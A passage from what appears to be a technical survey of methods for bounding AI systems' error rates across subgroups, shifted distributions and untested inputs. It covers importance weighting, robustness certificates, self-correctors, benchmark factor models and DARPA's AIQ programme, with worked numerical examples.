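Existing datasets are often too small to bound error in every subgroup. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), a preprint, studies systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough. It aimed to limit error to 10 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, for each type of request. On the dataset MASSIVE, this worked for only one of eight types, which had 167 examples. The others had between 32 and 78, and the method needs about 120. On a second dataset, the largest type had 16 examples, and the method worked for none of the types. The preprint recommends an overall guarantee, with informal monitoring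 of each type. That is sensible with so little data, but it provides no guarantee for the worst group.

The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes combine. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that detecting a large gap between some group and the average takes a number of random samples proportional to the number of groups. If the auditor instead tests the average gap over the worst few groups, the number of samples grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. An auditor who can choose which groups to sample from needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on how many groups there are. However, averaging over the worst few groups can hide one very bad group.

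When groups overlap, one sample can be used for many of them. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, to set margins that hold for a whole collection of groups. The confidence level of these margins is only approximate in small samples.

### Environments that share inputs

Wu and colleagues prove that the factor $m$ is unavoidable when the environments have nothing in common. In their construction, each environment contains a single input, and a separate coin toss decides whether the system fails on it with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$ or $1/2-2\varepsilon$. Estimating this probability to within $\varepsilon$ requires distinguishing the two cases, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Results on one input give no information about the others, so all $m$ environments together require on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$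 runs. Estimating only the worst-group error is no easier, because any of the environments could be the worst.

The proof uses error rates near one half, where right-or-wrong results are noisiest. Bounding the error of a system that rarely fails takes far fewer tests per environment, as the figure of 299 shows, but still requires testing in every environment.

If the environments share inputs, one test can count towards several of them. The tester draws $n$ inputs $z$ from a common proposal distribution $q$, which must be able to produce any input that the environments can. To estimate the failure rate $\mu_i$ in environment $i$, the tester uses importance weighting and multiplies each loss by $p_i(z)/q(z)$, where $p_i$ is the environment's distribution. Inputs that are more common in the environment than in the proposal count for more, and the expected value of the weighted loss is $\mu_i$.

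A few inputs with very large weights can distort the average. Wu and colleagues therefore use a median of means, which divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. This keeps a minority of distorted blocks from distorting the final estimate.

The number of tests depends on how well one proposal can serve all the environments. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius:

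$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\|q), \qquad \chi^2(p_i\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The radius is 0 if all the environments are identical and $m-1$ if no two of them share an input. Their upper bound on the number of tests is

$$n = O\left(\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that the weighted losses have variance at most $1+V$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ tests is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 1/8. The median of the block averages is off by more than $\varepsilon$ only if at least half the blocks are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. If the number of blocks is a large enough multiple of $\log(m/\delta)$, this probability is at most $\delta/m$ in each of the $m$ environments, so the probability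 of such an error in any environment is at most $\delta$.

Suppose a firm sells an adder to 50 customers, and each customer's sums come uniformly from its own half of the 10<sup>8</sup> pairs. With a uniform proposal, $p_i/q$ is 2 on the customer's half and 0 elsewhere. For any environments whose densities are at most twice the proposal,

$$\chi^2(p_i\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_i}\left[\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}\right]-1 \le 2-1 = 1$$

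so $V$ is at most 1. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the total numbers of tests are:

| Method | 50 environments | 500 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Test each environment separately | 76,050 | 990,500 |
| Weighted losses, median of means | 83,200 | 108,800 |
| Weighted losses, plain average | 6,081 | 7,923 |

The second row uses the block size from the proof, and at 50 environments it is worse than no sharing. The plain average does much better here because no weight exceeds 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The median of means is more useful when a few weights are very large.

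A tester who only needs an upper bound can use a simpler argument. If each environment's density is at most twice the proposal's, its failure rate is also at most twice the proposal's. If 598 tests drawn from the proposal produce no failures, they bound its failure rate at 0.5 per cent and the rate in every environment at 1 per cent, however many environments there are. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), a preprint, transfers bounds between distributions in this way, with an allowance for rare inputs that fall outside the region where the density limit holds. The method is less useful for a system that fails often, because a failure rate of 10 per cent under the proposal gives a bound of 20 per cent for the environments.

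All these weighting methods require the density ratio, or at least a bound on it. Evaluators who generate test inputs with their own sampler can often calculate the ratio, but nobody knows the probability that a real customer will write a particular email.

Wu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. A tester who draws from a fixed proposal needs at least on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ tests if no environment puts much more probability than the proposal on extremely rare inputs. The result extends to testers who choose inputs adaptively, under a similar condition.

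The condition matters because such inputs can inflate $V$ without affecting the error much. Suppose an environment matches the proposal except in a region with probability one in a thousand in the environment and one in a billion under the proposal. The χ² divergence is then about 1,000, yet ignoring the region changes the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. It is an open problem whether some other measure of overlap would avoid the condition. Wu and colleagues construct families with $V$ at most 1 in which estimating every failure rate requires on the order of $(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ tests, so the logarithm of $m$ cannot be removed in general.

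When there are infinitely many environments, the tester can choose a finite set so that every environment is close to at least one member. Close here means a small total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an environment is within $\varepsilon/2$ of a member, their failure rates differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The tester estimates each member's failure rate and uses that estimate for the environments close to it.

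In one example, each value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is a separate environment that produces strings of $k$ bits, where each bit is 1 with probability $\theta$. With 100 bits and a margin of 5 percentage points, a grid of 4,001 values of $\theta$ is fine enough. Testing each grid point separately would be wasteful because neighbouring values produce much the same strings. The factor $1+V$ is at most about 13 here, and it grows only with the square root of $k$.

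### Every subgroup above a given size

A model may perform worst on a group that nobody thought to list. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) covers all groups above a minimum size. The work was first published as a 2021 conference paper and later appeared in the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

The evaluator chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as a patient's age and race, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the failure rate among inputs with the same attributes, and $Q(\beta)$ the $\beta$-quantile of $\mu(Z)$. The worst average error over all subpopulations $S$ with a share of at least $\alpha$ is

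$$W_\alpha = \sup_S \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim S}[\mu(Z)] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(1-t)\,dt$$

The integral is a tail average, the mean failure rate over the share $\alpha$ of the population with the highest conditional failure rates.

If $Z$ is the addition task, Cascade's $W_\alpha$ is 9 per cent for subgroups of at least 5 per cent of the pairs, and 100 per cent for subgroups of 0.45 per cent. Scatter's $W_\alpha$ is about 0.45 per cent for subgroups of any size, because all 18 tasks have similar failure rates. If $Z$ is the pair of numbers, a subgroup can consist entirely of failing pairs, and Scatter's $W_\alpha$ is as high as Cascade's. The choice of attributes therefore determines which subgroups the bound covers.

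The evaluator can also set an acceptable error and find the smallest subgroup size at which $W_\alpha$ stays below it. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. With tasks as the attribute and an acceptable error of 5 per cent, Cascade's certificate is 9 per cent of the pairs. A small certificate is good because the error then stays acceptable even in small subgroups.

Estimating $W_\alpha$ is difficult because each test shows one loss, never the conditional failure rate $\mu(Z)$. The procedure has two stages:

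1. On part of the data, train a model to predict the loss from the attributes.
2. On the rest, average the predictions over the worst share $\alpha$, and correct them by the average difference between actual and predicted losses among those inputs.

Swapping the parts and averaging the answers uses all the data. The main improvement on the 2021 version is the correction, which lets the final estimate converge at the usual rate even when the predictions improve more slowly.

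The error margins grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving the minimum subgroup size doubles them. They also include a term for how well the prediction model can represent the true pattern of failures, which the evaluator cannot observe. If the model is given the digits of Cascade's inputs but doesn't learn the carry rule, it will predict a 0.45 per cent failure rate for every input, and the procedure will report roughly that figure, instead of 9 per cent, for subgroups that make up 5 per cent of inputs. The crude bound $\mu_P/\alpha$ doesn't depend on the prediction model and holds for every choice of attributes, though it may be much too high.

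### Distributions close to the tested one

Another family consists of all distributions within a certain distance of the one tested. Most of the earlier methods for such families required the model to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the input have a limited effect. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, dropped this requirement by measuring distance differently. The Hellinger distance $H$ between distributions $P$ and $Q$ satisfies

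$$1 - H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length one, so the distance between two distributions corresponds to the angle between their vectors. A geometric inequality then limits how much the expected loss can differ between the two distributions.

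The theorem covers any bounded loss and uses only its mean and variance under $P$. For right-or-wrong grading, it simplifies to

$$\mu_Q \le \sin^2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\mu_P} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\right)$$

for every $Q$ within distance $\rho$, as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. With a failure rate of 1 per cent under $P$, the bound is 5.7 per cent at a distance of 0.1 and 14 per cent at 0.2. Even a system that never fails under $P$ gets a bound of 2 per cent at a distance of 0.1, since $Q$ may put that much probability on inputs that $P$ never produces. In practice, the evaluator estimates the mean and variance from random samples and allows for the uncertainty in both. Weber and colleagues applied the method to large image classifiers and to the language model BERT.

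The bound can be exact but is hard to use, as in the accounts office, where Cascade fails on a fifth of the sums. If the office's distribution differs from the uniform one only in how often Cascade's failing sums occur, the distance between the two is about 0.28, and the bound at that radius is 20 per cent, the same as the office's failure rate. But an evaluator would have to know how common the failing sums are in the office to calculate that distance. An evaluator who instead chose a radius of 0.1 as a reasonable precaution would get a bound of about 4 per cent.

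Later work has mostly returned to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between inputs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a preprint, bounds the error on every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance, but it needs a limit on the model's sensitivity derived from the model's parameters. *Concave Certificates* (2026), also a preprint, notes that a common alternative based on gradients isn't a true upper bound. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026), a third preprint, treats the model as a black box and searches for damaging shifts, such as higher debts among a credit model's applicants. This search can reveal weaknesses, but finding none doesn't establish a bound. The 2022 certificate is still useful for evaluators who have only a language model's outputs, provided they can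 justify their choice of radius.

### Most scenarios instead of all

An evaluator who cannot run enough tests to bound the error in every environment can bound it in most of them. Suppose the firm has 500 customers. The evaluator picks 62 of them at random and runs 299 random tests from each one's distribution. A customer whose true error is above 1 per cent would pass all 299 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. If more than 5 per cent of customers had such an error, the chance that all 62 would pass would be below 5 per cent. If all 62 do pass, the evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of customers have an error of at most 1 per cent. This takes 18,538 tests, compared with 149,500 to run 299 for every customer. The guarantee does not limit the error for the remaining 25 customers.

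Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, a December preprint, extend this idea to a whole curve of quantiles. They ask how closely a language model's simulated survey answers match those of real people, but their method accepts other measures of error too. Scenario $j$, here a survey question, has a discrepancy $\Delta_j$ between the true human average and the simulated one. The evaluator sees only a sample of human answers, so the method proceeds as follows:

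1. For each scenario, compute a confidence set that contains the true human average with probability $\gamma_j$.
2. Take the largest discrepancy $\hat\Delta_j$ that is consistent with this set.
3. To cover a share $\tau$ of new scenarios, use the quantile of the $\hat\Delta_j$ at level $\bar\gamma\tau + (1-\bar\gamma)$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the $\gamma_j$.

The level in the last step is higher than $\tau$ because some confidence sets do not contain the true value, so some of the hardest scenarios look easier than they are. With $\bar\gamma$ at one half, covering 90 per cent of scenarios requires the 95 per cent quantile. A higher $\gamma_j$ reduces this adjustment but widens the confidence sets, so the preprint raises $\gamma_j$ as the number of human answers grows.

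Iyengar and colleagues tested four language models on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with about 500 human answers and 200 simulated ones for each. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80 per cent of the questions but had large discrepancies on the hardest ones. GPT-4o had the lowest discrepancy curve throughout. GPT-5 mini was close behind but had large discrepancies on a few questions. The curve also gives the average discrepancy over the worst share of scenarios.

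These curves use the adjustment for a very large number of scenarios, and the guarantee for 235 scenarios is much weaker. Under the preprint's formula, an evaluator who wants to cover 90 per cent of new questions with 95 per cent confidence must use the largest of the 235 values, and even then the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 79 per cent. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that their inequalities are conservative for small numbers of scenarios. They also assume that the scenarios are drawn independently from the population of interest, but questions chosen by survey designers may not be.

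### As groups shrink to single inputs

The smaller the groups, the closer the worst-group error comes to the worst-case error. The inequality $\mu_g \le \mu_P/w_g$ shows what this costs. To limit error to 5 per cent in every subgroup above a given size, including subgroups that nobody has named, the tester needs an overall bound of 5 per cent times that size. The numbers of clean random tests for the addition example, at 95 per cent confidence, are:

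| Smallest protected subgroup | Pairs in it | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the domain | 20,000,000 | 299 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 599,145 |
| One pair | 1 | about 6 billion |

The problem remains even if the groups are listed in advance. If every pair is its own environment, no two environments share an input, so $1+V$ equals 10<sup>8</sup> and importance weighting doesn't reduce the number of tests. The direct method has to test every pair. For a deterministic adder, one test per pair is enough, or 100 million in total. An adder that fails at random needs 299 runs without an error on each pair, or about 30 billion in total, to certify that its worst-case error is at most 1 per cent.

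## Using structure to reach untested inputs

Black-box tests alone can't bound the worst-case error unless they cover the whole domain, because a right answer on one input puts no limit on the error at another. A structural assumption is a premise about the system or the domain that supplies such a limit, so a small test can be enough if the premise is true. The evaluator also needs a way to check the premise, because the bound isn't guaranteed if the premise is false.

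### Smoothness

The simplest premise is that the expected loss changes gradually from one input to the next. For some constant $L$ and every two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$,

$$|e(x)-e(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. Every input lies within the covering radius $\rho$ of some tested input $s$, so its loss is at most $e(s)+L\rho$. Taking the largest value on both sides gives

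$$\max_x e(x) \le \max_{s \in S} e(s) + L\rho$$

Suppose a speech recogniser has to handle varying levels of background noise and speeds of speech, both scaled from 0 to 1. The loss at each combination is the average share of words the recogniser gets wrong, and the distance between two combinations is the larger of their differences in noise and speed. A grid of 25 combinations has a covering radius of 0.1. If $L$ is 0.5 and the error is at most 4 per cent at every grid point, the error is at most 4 + 5 = 9 per cent everywhere.

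In practice, the tester has to estimate the error at each grid point. With 1,000 recordings at each, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which raises the bound to 12.9 per cent. Cutting the smoothness term from 5 percentage points to 1 requires a grid of 625 combinations.

Tests can refute a value of $L$ but can't confirm one. Two grid points 0.2 apart with errors of 4 and 16 per cent have a slope of 0.6, which rules out $L = 0.5$. But even if the tests find no such pair, error could still peak sharply between the grid points. Estimating $L$ from the steepest slope in the data is therefore circular, because the estimate will be too low exactly when the tests have missed a peak.

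The premise is useless for a deterministic adder scored right or wrong. Each loss is 0 or 1, and neighbouring pairs are at distance 1. If $L$ is less than 1, no two neighbours can have different losses, so the adder must be right on every pair or wrong on every pair. If $L$ is 1 or more, any test set that leaves out a pair has $L\rho \ge 1$, and the bound is 100 per cent. Cascade, the adder that fails when a carry runs through two further columns, gets 553 + 446 right and 554 + 446 wrong, so its $L$ must be at least 1.

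Free text has the same problem. In the example from Ren and colleagues, a one-letter misspelling of "medicine" reversed a model's answer. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites a study in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions significantly lowered models' scores, even though shuffling leaves the meaning unchanged. An evaluator could choose a distance that treats such edits as large, but the covering radius would then grow.

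Smoothness is more plausible for averages over many questions than for single answers. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) relies on smoothness of averages. Its method uses language models to divide a domain into capabilities and write tasks for each. It then places the capabilities in a continuous space and fits a function from position to average score. It uses this function to estimate scores for untested capabilities and choose what to test next. To turn an estimate into a bound, the evaluator would still need a justified value of $L$, and the bound would not apply to single questions.

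### Parity functions

Algebraic structure can help evaluators draw conclusions about untested inputs even when every answer is either right or wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which take a string of bits and output 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator might know that a system computes some parity function but not whether it is the intended one.

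Any wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs. Because it differs from the correct function, at least one input bit affects only one of the two. Flipping that bit changes one function's output but not the other's, so the functions agree on exactly one of any two inputs that differ only in that bit. The whole domain divides into such pairs, so the functions disagree on half of it.

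Each random test therefore has an even chance of exposing a wrong function, so 20 tests miss it about once in a million times, however long the strings are. For 40-bit strings, 40 chosen tests show with certainty whether the function is wrong. Each test string has a single 1 in a different position, and the output shows whether the function uses that position.

This reasoning depends entirely on the premise that the system computes a parity function. A system that computes the right parity except on a hidden interval of 2,001 inputs would probably pass all these tests, but it isn't a parity function. The tester can check the premise with the linearity test of Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Each round draws two random strings $x$ and $y$ and checks whether the system's outputs $g$ satisfy

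$$g(x) \oplus g(y) = g(x \oplus y)$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. A parity function passes every round. If the system differs from every parity function on at least a small share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, each round fails with probability at least a constant times $\varepsilon$, as *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) restates the result.

A long run of passes on the linearity test shows that the system is close to a parity function, but not that it is one. If the system differs from a parity function on 2,001 of the 2<sup>40</sup> inputs, a round fails about five times in a billion. The tester would need about 180 million rounds on average to see one failure, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

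### Correcting a system with its own answers

Rubinfeld and colleagues showed how to use the same structure to get a reliable answer on any chosen input from a program $g$ that is right on only most inputs. To compute the parity of $x$, the user draws a random string $r$ and takes $g(x \oplus r) \oplus g(r)$. Both $x \oplus r$ and $r$ are uniformly random whatever $x$ is, so if $g$ is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example with 2,001 exceptions, this probability is less than four in a billion for every input, including the exceptions.

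This procedure is a self-corrector. It also works for addition modulo 10,000, which keeps only the last four digits of the sum. To add $x$ and $y$, with all arithmetic modulo 10,000:

1. Draw two numbers $r$ and $s$ uniformly from 0 to 9999.
2. Ask the adder for $r+s$ and, separately, for $(x-r)+(y-s)$.
3. Add the two answers.
4. Repeat with new random numbers for $N$ rounds, and return the most common result.

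Cascade gets 6375 + 3625 wrong, for example. If $r$ is 2108 and $s$ is 7451, the two questions are 2108 + 7451 and 4267 + 6174. Cascade answers both correctly, with 9559 and 0441. These add up to 10,000, and its last four digits, 0000, are the correct answer to the original question.

Asking Cascade the original question again would only repeat the mistake, but random splitting replaces the question with a new pair of questions in each round. Both are uniformly random pairs on their own, so a failure rate of $\mu$ makes a round wrong with probability at most $q = 2\mu$. For an odd number of rounds, the final answer is wrong with probability at most

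$$\sum_{i>N/2}\binom{N}{i}q^i(1-q)^{N-i}$$

If the last four digits of Cascade's answer are wrong on all 450,000 of its failing pairs, then $\mu$ is 0.45 per cent and $q$ is 0.9 per cent:

| Rounds | Questions per sum | Largest error on any pair, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.024% |
| 5 | 10 | 7.2 in a million |
| 9 | 18 | 7.2 in a billion |

Cascade's own worst-case error is 100 per cent. With 11 rounds, the user can draw the random numbers once and reuse them for every sum. The expected number of wrong pairs in the whole domain is then at most 0.024, so there is at least a 97.6 per cent chance that no pair is wrong.

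The user needs only an upper bound on $\mu$. With the 0.299 per cent bound from 1,000 error-free random tests, five rounds of splitting limit the error on every pair to about 2.1 in a million, with the same 95 per cent confidence. The certificate covers the adder only when it is used with its corrector.

The calculation assumes that the adder's answer to a pair, or the probability of each possible answer, doesn't depend on earlier questions or change between the test and later use. For a language model, this requires a new session for each question, with the same model version and prompt wording. Each question is then indistinguishable from a random test question, so a model without memory can't treat it differently. A model that retains the first question of a round could in principle identify the second and answer it wrongly. Updating the model after the test also breaks the assumption.

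Self-correction is no practical use for addition, because anyone who can carry out step 3 can add $x$ and $y$ directly. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, rules out such cases by requiring the tester and corrector to be "different", meaning that they must do something easier than computing the function itself. Multiplication meets this requirement. The corrector splits both factors and uses

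$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

so it needs four products from the program but only has to add them. If the program is wrong at most once in 16 times, a round is wrong at most a quarter of the time. The guide's formula for the number of rounds, $12\ln(1/\beta)$, gives 166 for an error probability $\beta$ of one in a million.

The failure rate can also be tested without an answer key. A self-tester for multiplication modulo $R$ checks that the program's answers for $x_1y$ and $x_2y$ add up to its answer for $(x_1+x_2)y$. A program that always outputs 0 would pass this check, so the self-tester also checks that increasing one factor by 1 increases the answer by the other factor. With the constants in Warmbrand's guide, about 15,400 calls are enough to accept programs with a failure rate of up to 1 in 864 and reject those with a rate of 1 in 16 or more, with 95 per cent probability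 in each case. This number doesn't depend on the size of the domain. Devadas and Rubinfeld prove a similar result for linear functions on finite ranges of ordinary integers in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (2014).

All these functions are random self-reducible, which means that the answer on any input is easy to compute from the answers on a few other inputs, each random on its own. Warmbrand lists modular exponentiation and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials among such functions. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a corrector by Richard Lipton covers every function that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that searches for such relations automatically and found one for the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks use. But nobody has a general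 way to split a legal question into random legal questions whose answers combine to answer the original.

Talwar uses self-correctors for a different problem, evaluating a model that may have seen the test set during training. If the evaluator sees only the model's answers on that set, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of inputs account for nearly all of the target distribution. Talwar shows that an evaluator who can also query the model on new, unlabelled inputs can do better for some classes of functions, because self-correctors reduce the need for fresh answer keys. Talwar finds shuffling multiple-choice options somewhat reminiscent of self-correction. The resemblance is loose, since shuffling doesn't change the question being asked, and a model that doesn't know the answer can fail on every version.

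### Shared capability factors

A different kind of structure connects whole tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests that a few underlying factors determine most scores. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, turn this into a premise. They assume that the score of model $i$ on task $j$ is

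$$s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j + \text{noise}$$

where the vector $u_i$ lists the model's capabilities and $v_j$ how much the task draws on each. If the vectors have $r$ entries, the table of scores without noise has rank at most $r$.

Suppose a model's scores depend on two factors. Task A depends only on the first, task B only on the second, and task C on both equally. A model that scores 80 on A and 60 on B should score 70 on C. If the evaluator runs only A, the second factor could be anything from 0 to 100, so the score on C could be anything from 40 to 90. Karuturi and colleagues prove more generally that when scores depend on $r$ factors, a benchmark with fewer than $r$ tasks can't give a useful certificate for unseen tasks.

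The tasks also have to differ enough. Suppose the evaluator replaces B with task D, which depends 90 per cent on the first factor and 10 per cent on the second. An error of one point in the score on D then shifts the estimate of the second factor by 10 points and the prediction for C by 5. With B, the same error would shift the prediction by only half a point. In general, the noise in $k$ benchmark scores has a combined size of about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in one score. Solving for the model's capabilities can magnify it by up to $1/\sigma_{\min}(V_B)$, where $V_B$ is the matrix of the benchmark tasks' vectors and $\sigma_{\min}$ its smallest singular value, which is close to 0 if the tasks barely distinguish some combination of factors. The certificate's width therefore grows as

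$$O\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{\sigma_{\min}(V_B)}\right)$$

The paper calls this an oracle certificate, which normally means that it treats some unknown quantities as known, here presumably the task vectors.

Karuturi and colleagues tested the idea on the scores of 157 language models on 86 tasks from six benchmark suites. The effective rank was 8, so about eight factors accounted for most of the pattern. When tasks were chosen to make the certificates narrow, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true score at a rate within 0.8 percentage points of 95 per cent, and they were half as wide as intervals from randomly chosen tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found simpler structure in another collection of public scores. Their method, BenchPress, uses only two factors and recovers held-out scores to within 4.6 points.

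Predicting held-out scores is a fair test of the premise for tasks like those in the table. It is a poor test for a task that needs something none of the others measure, or for a model unlike the earlier ones. If every adder in an evaluator's records had about the same accuracy on all 18 addition tasks, one factor would explain the whole table. After Cascade scored 100 per cent on the first 17 tasks, the evaluator would predict 100 per cent for the last, on which Cascade would score 0.

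Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, a June preprint, tries to measure how much a suite of benchmarks leaves unseen. The first step is to count how many independent things $k$ benchmarks measure. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between their scores, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension of $k$ benchmarks equals $k$ if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they all rank and space the models identically. It was between 2.86 and 4.80 for the better half of models on three leaderboards with 6 to 12 benchmarks each. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks had an effective dimension of 7.12 across all models and 5.71 for the better half of them.

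Wang represents a model's capabilities as a convex shape and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two shapes can match in every measured direction and differ in between. The argument is the Lipschitz bound again, with directions in place of inputs. Width changes gradually with direction, so the possible difference depends on how far any direction lies from the nearest measured one. For $m$ benchmarks with well-spread directions, the difference within the measured dimensions is at most

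$$\varepsilon + CR\,m^{-1/(d_{\text{eff}}-1)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the measurement tolerance, $R$ the spread of the model population and $C$ a factor that grows slowly with $m$ and $d_{\text{eff}}$. Halving the second term takes about four times as many benchmarks in three dimensions and 16 times as many in five.

Two models can differ by up to $2R$ outside the measured dimensions, however many questions the evaluator adds to the existing benchmarks. Only a benchmark that measures something new can help. Wang proposes choosing benchmarks by the share of the variation in scores that their directions cover, and finds that 7 of 12 are enough to cover 90 per cent. But this is a share of the variation across those 12 benchmarks, so it doesn't account for capabilities that none of them measures.

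The preprint's estimates of the blind spot for actual leaderboards are not convincing. Wang reports that it is between 26 and 385 times the score gap between the top two models. The calculation uses the largest angle between any direction and its nearest benchmark. By the preprint's definition, this angle can't exceed 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, but the reported values are between 1.88 and 2.10. The resulting blind spots are all larger than $2R$, the most that two models can differ in this framework, so they are uninformative. A simpler experiment is better evidence. Wang split 12 benchmarks at random into two halves 500 times, and the two halves had different top models in 92 per cent of the splits.

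Both papers concern task scores, which are averages, so neither limits the error on any single question. Wang says that the bounds apply to what benchmarks can distinguish, not to what models do.

### DARPA's search for a predictive theory

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is funding a broader attempt to find premises that support guarantees. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes a programme known as AIQ. The hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The programme divides the problem into three levels:

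| Level | What a theory should predict | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on untested problems near the tested ones | Predict held-out results to within 5 per cent |
| Classes of problems | Results across a whole region of problems that need the same capabilities | Predict which responses will be correct across abilities, problem types and domains |
| Natural classes | Which model designs suit which problems | Choose the best model for a class, such as Llama or Phi-2 for logical reasoning |

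DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each, the first for specific problems and classes of problems, and the second for combinations of classes and for model designs. One set of teams develops the theories, and another tests them on full-scale models. In the call, DARPA suggests possible tools, including scaling laws, information theory and Lipschitz continuity, but does not prescribe any. Lipschitz continuity may be hard to apply to language models. DARPA warns on the programme's web page that there is no reason to expect the same answers even to simple rewordings of a question.

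The 5 per cent target requires a prediction to be accurate, which is weaker than requiring a guarantee. A theory that predicted a perfect score for Cascade on random pairs would easily meet the target, since the true score is 99.55 per cent. Testers using the target would catch the mistake only if they also evaluated Cascade on the one task it always fails.

*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces the software company Kitware's $3.7 million contract to test the theories. Kitware's tool is MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance of Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit). The workshop paper *MAGNET* describes the intended process, in which a researcher writes an evaluation card that states a theoretical claim and its assumptions in a structured form. The tool then runs experiments on relevant benchmarks to see whether the claim holds. Kitware also plans to generate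 difficult problems from outside the original domain, which should make the tests harder to pass by luck.

A failed prediction shows that the theory or one of its assumptions is wrong, but a successful one is weaker evidence because MAGNET also runs a finite number of tests and can miss rare failures. A successful prediction supports a guarantee for untested inputs only to the extent that there are independent reasons to believe the theory's premises.

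Few results have been published so far. The MAGNET paper describes its work as an early-stage vision and its software as a prototype, and its abstract reports no test of a theory. In July 2026, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a keynote at an ICML workshop on the programme's first year. The keynote's abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, states that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The workshop accepted more than 100 papers, and ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) lists a white paper and challenge problems among its planned outcomes.

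Kitware's account of the workshop, *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), mentions recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A checked proof would establish that a guarantee follows from its premises, but someone would still have to show that a full-scale model satisfies those premises. The account doesn't report that any team has done this for any guarantee.

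## Searching for failures and estimating rare ones

An evaluator who has no trustworthy structural assumption can still look for failures directly by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause them. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail, but an unsuccessful search usually doesn't rule failures out.

A failure found by search gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. One wrong sum shows that a deterministic adder's worst-case error is 100 per cent. With a randomised system, the tester has to run the input again, because the first failure may have been a fluke. If the input fails in 8 of 20 fresh runs, the 95 per cent lower bound on its expected error is about 22 per cent, and the worst-case error is at least as high. Finding the failure doesn't show how often users will meet it, since the tester went looking for it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and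 colleagues, 2025) notes that optimised searches can find behaviours too rare to come up in practice.

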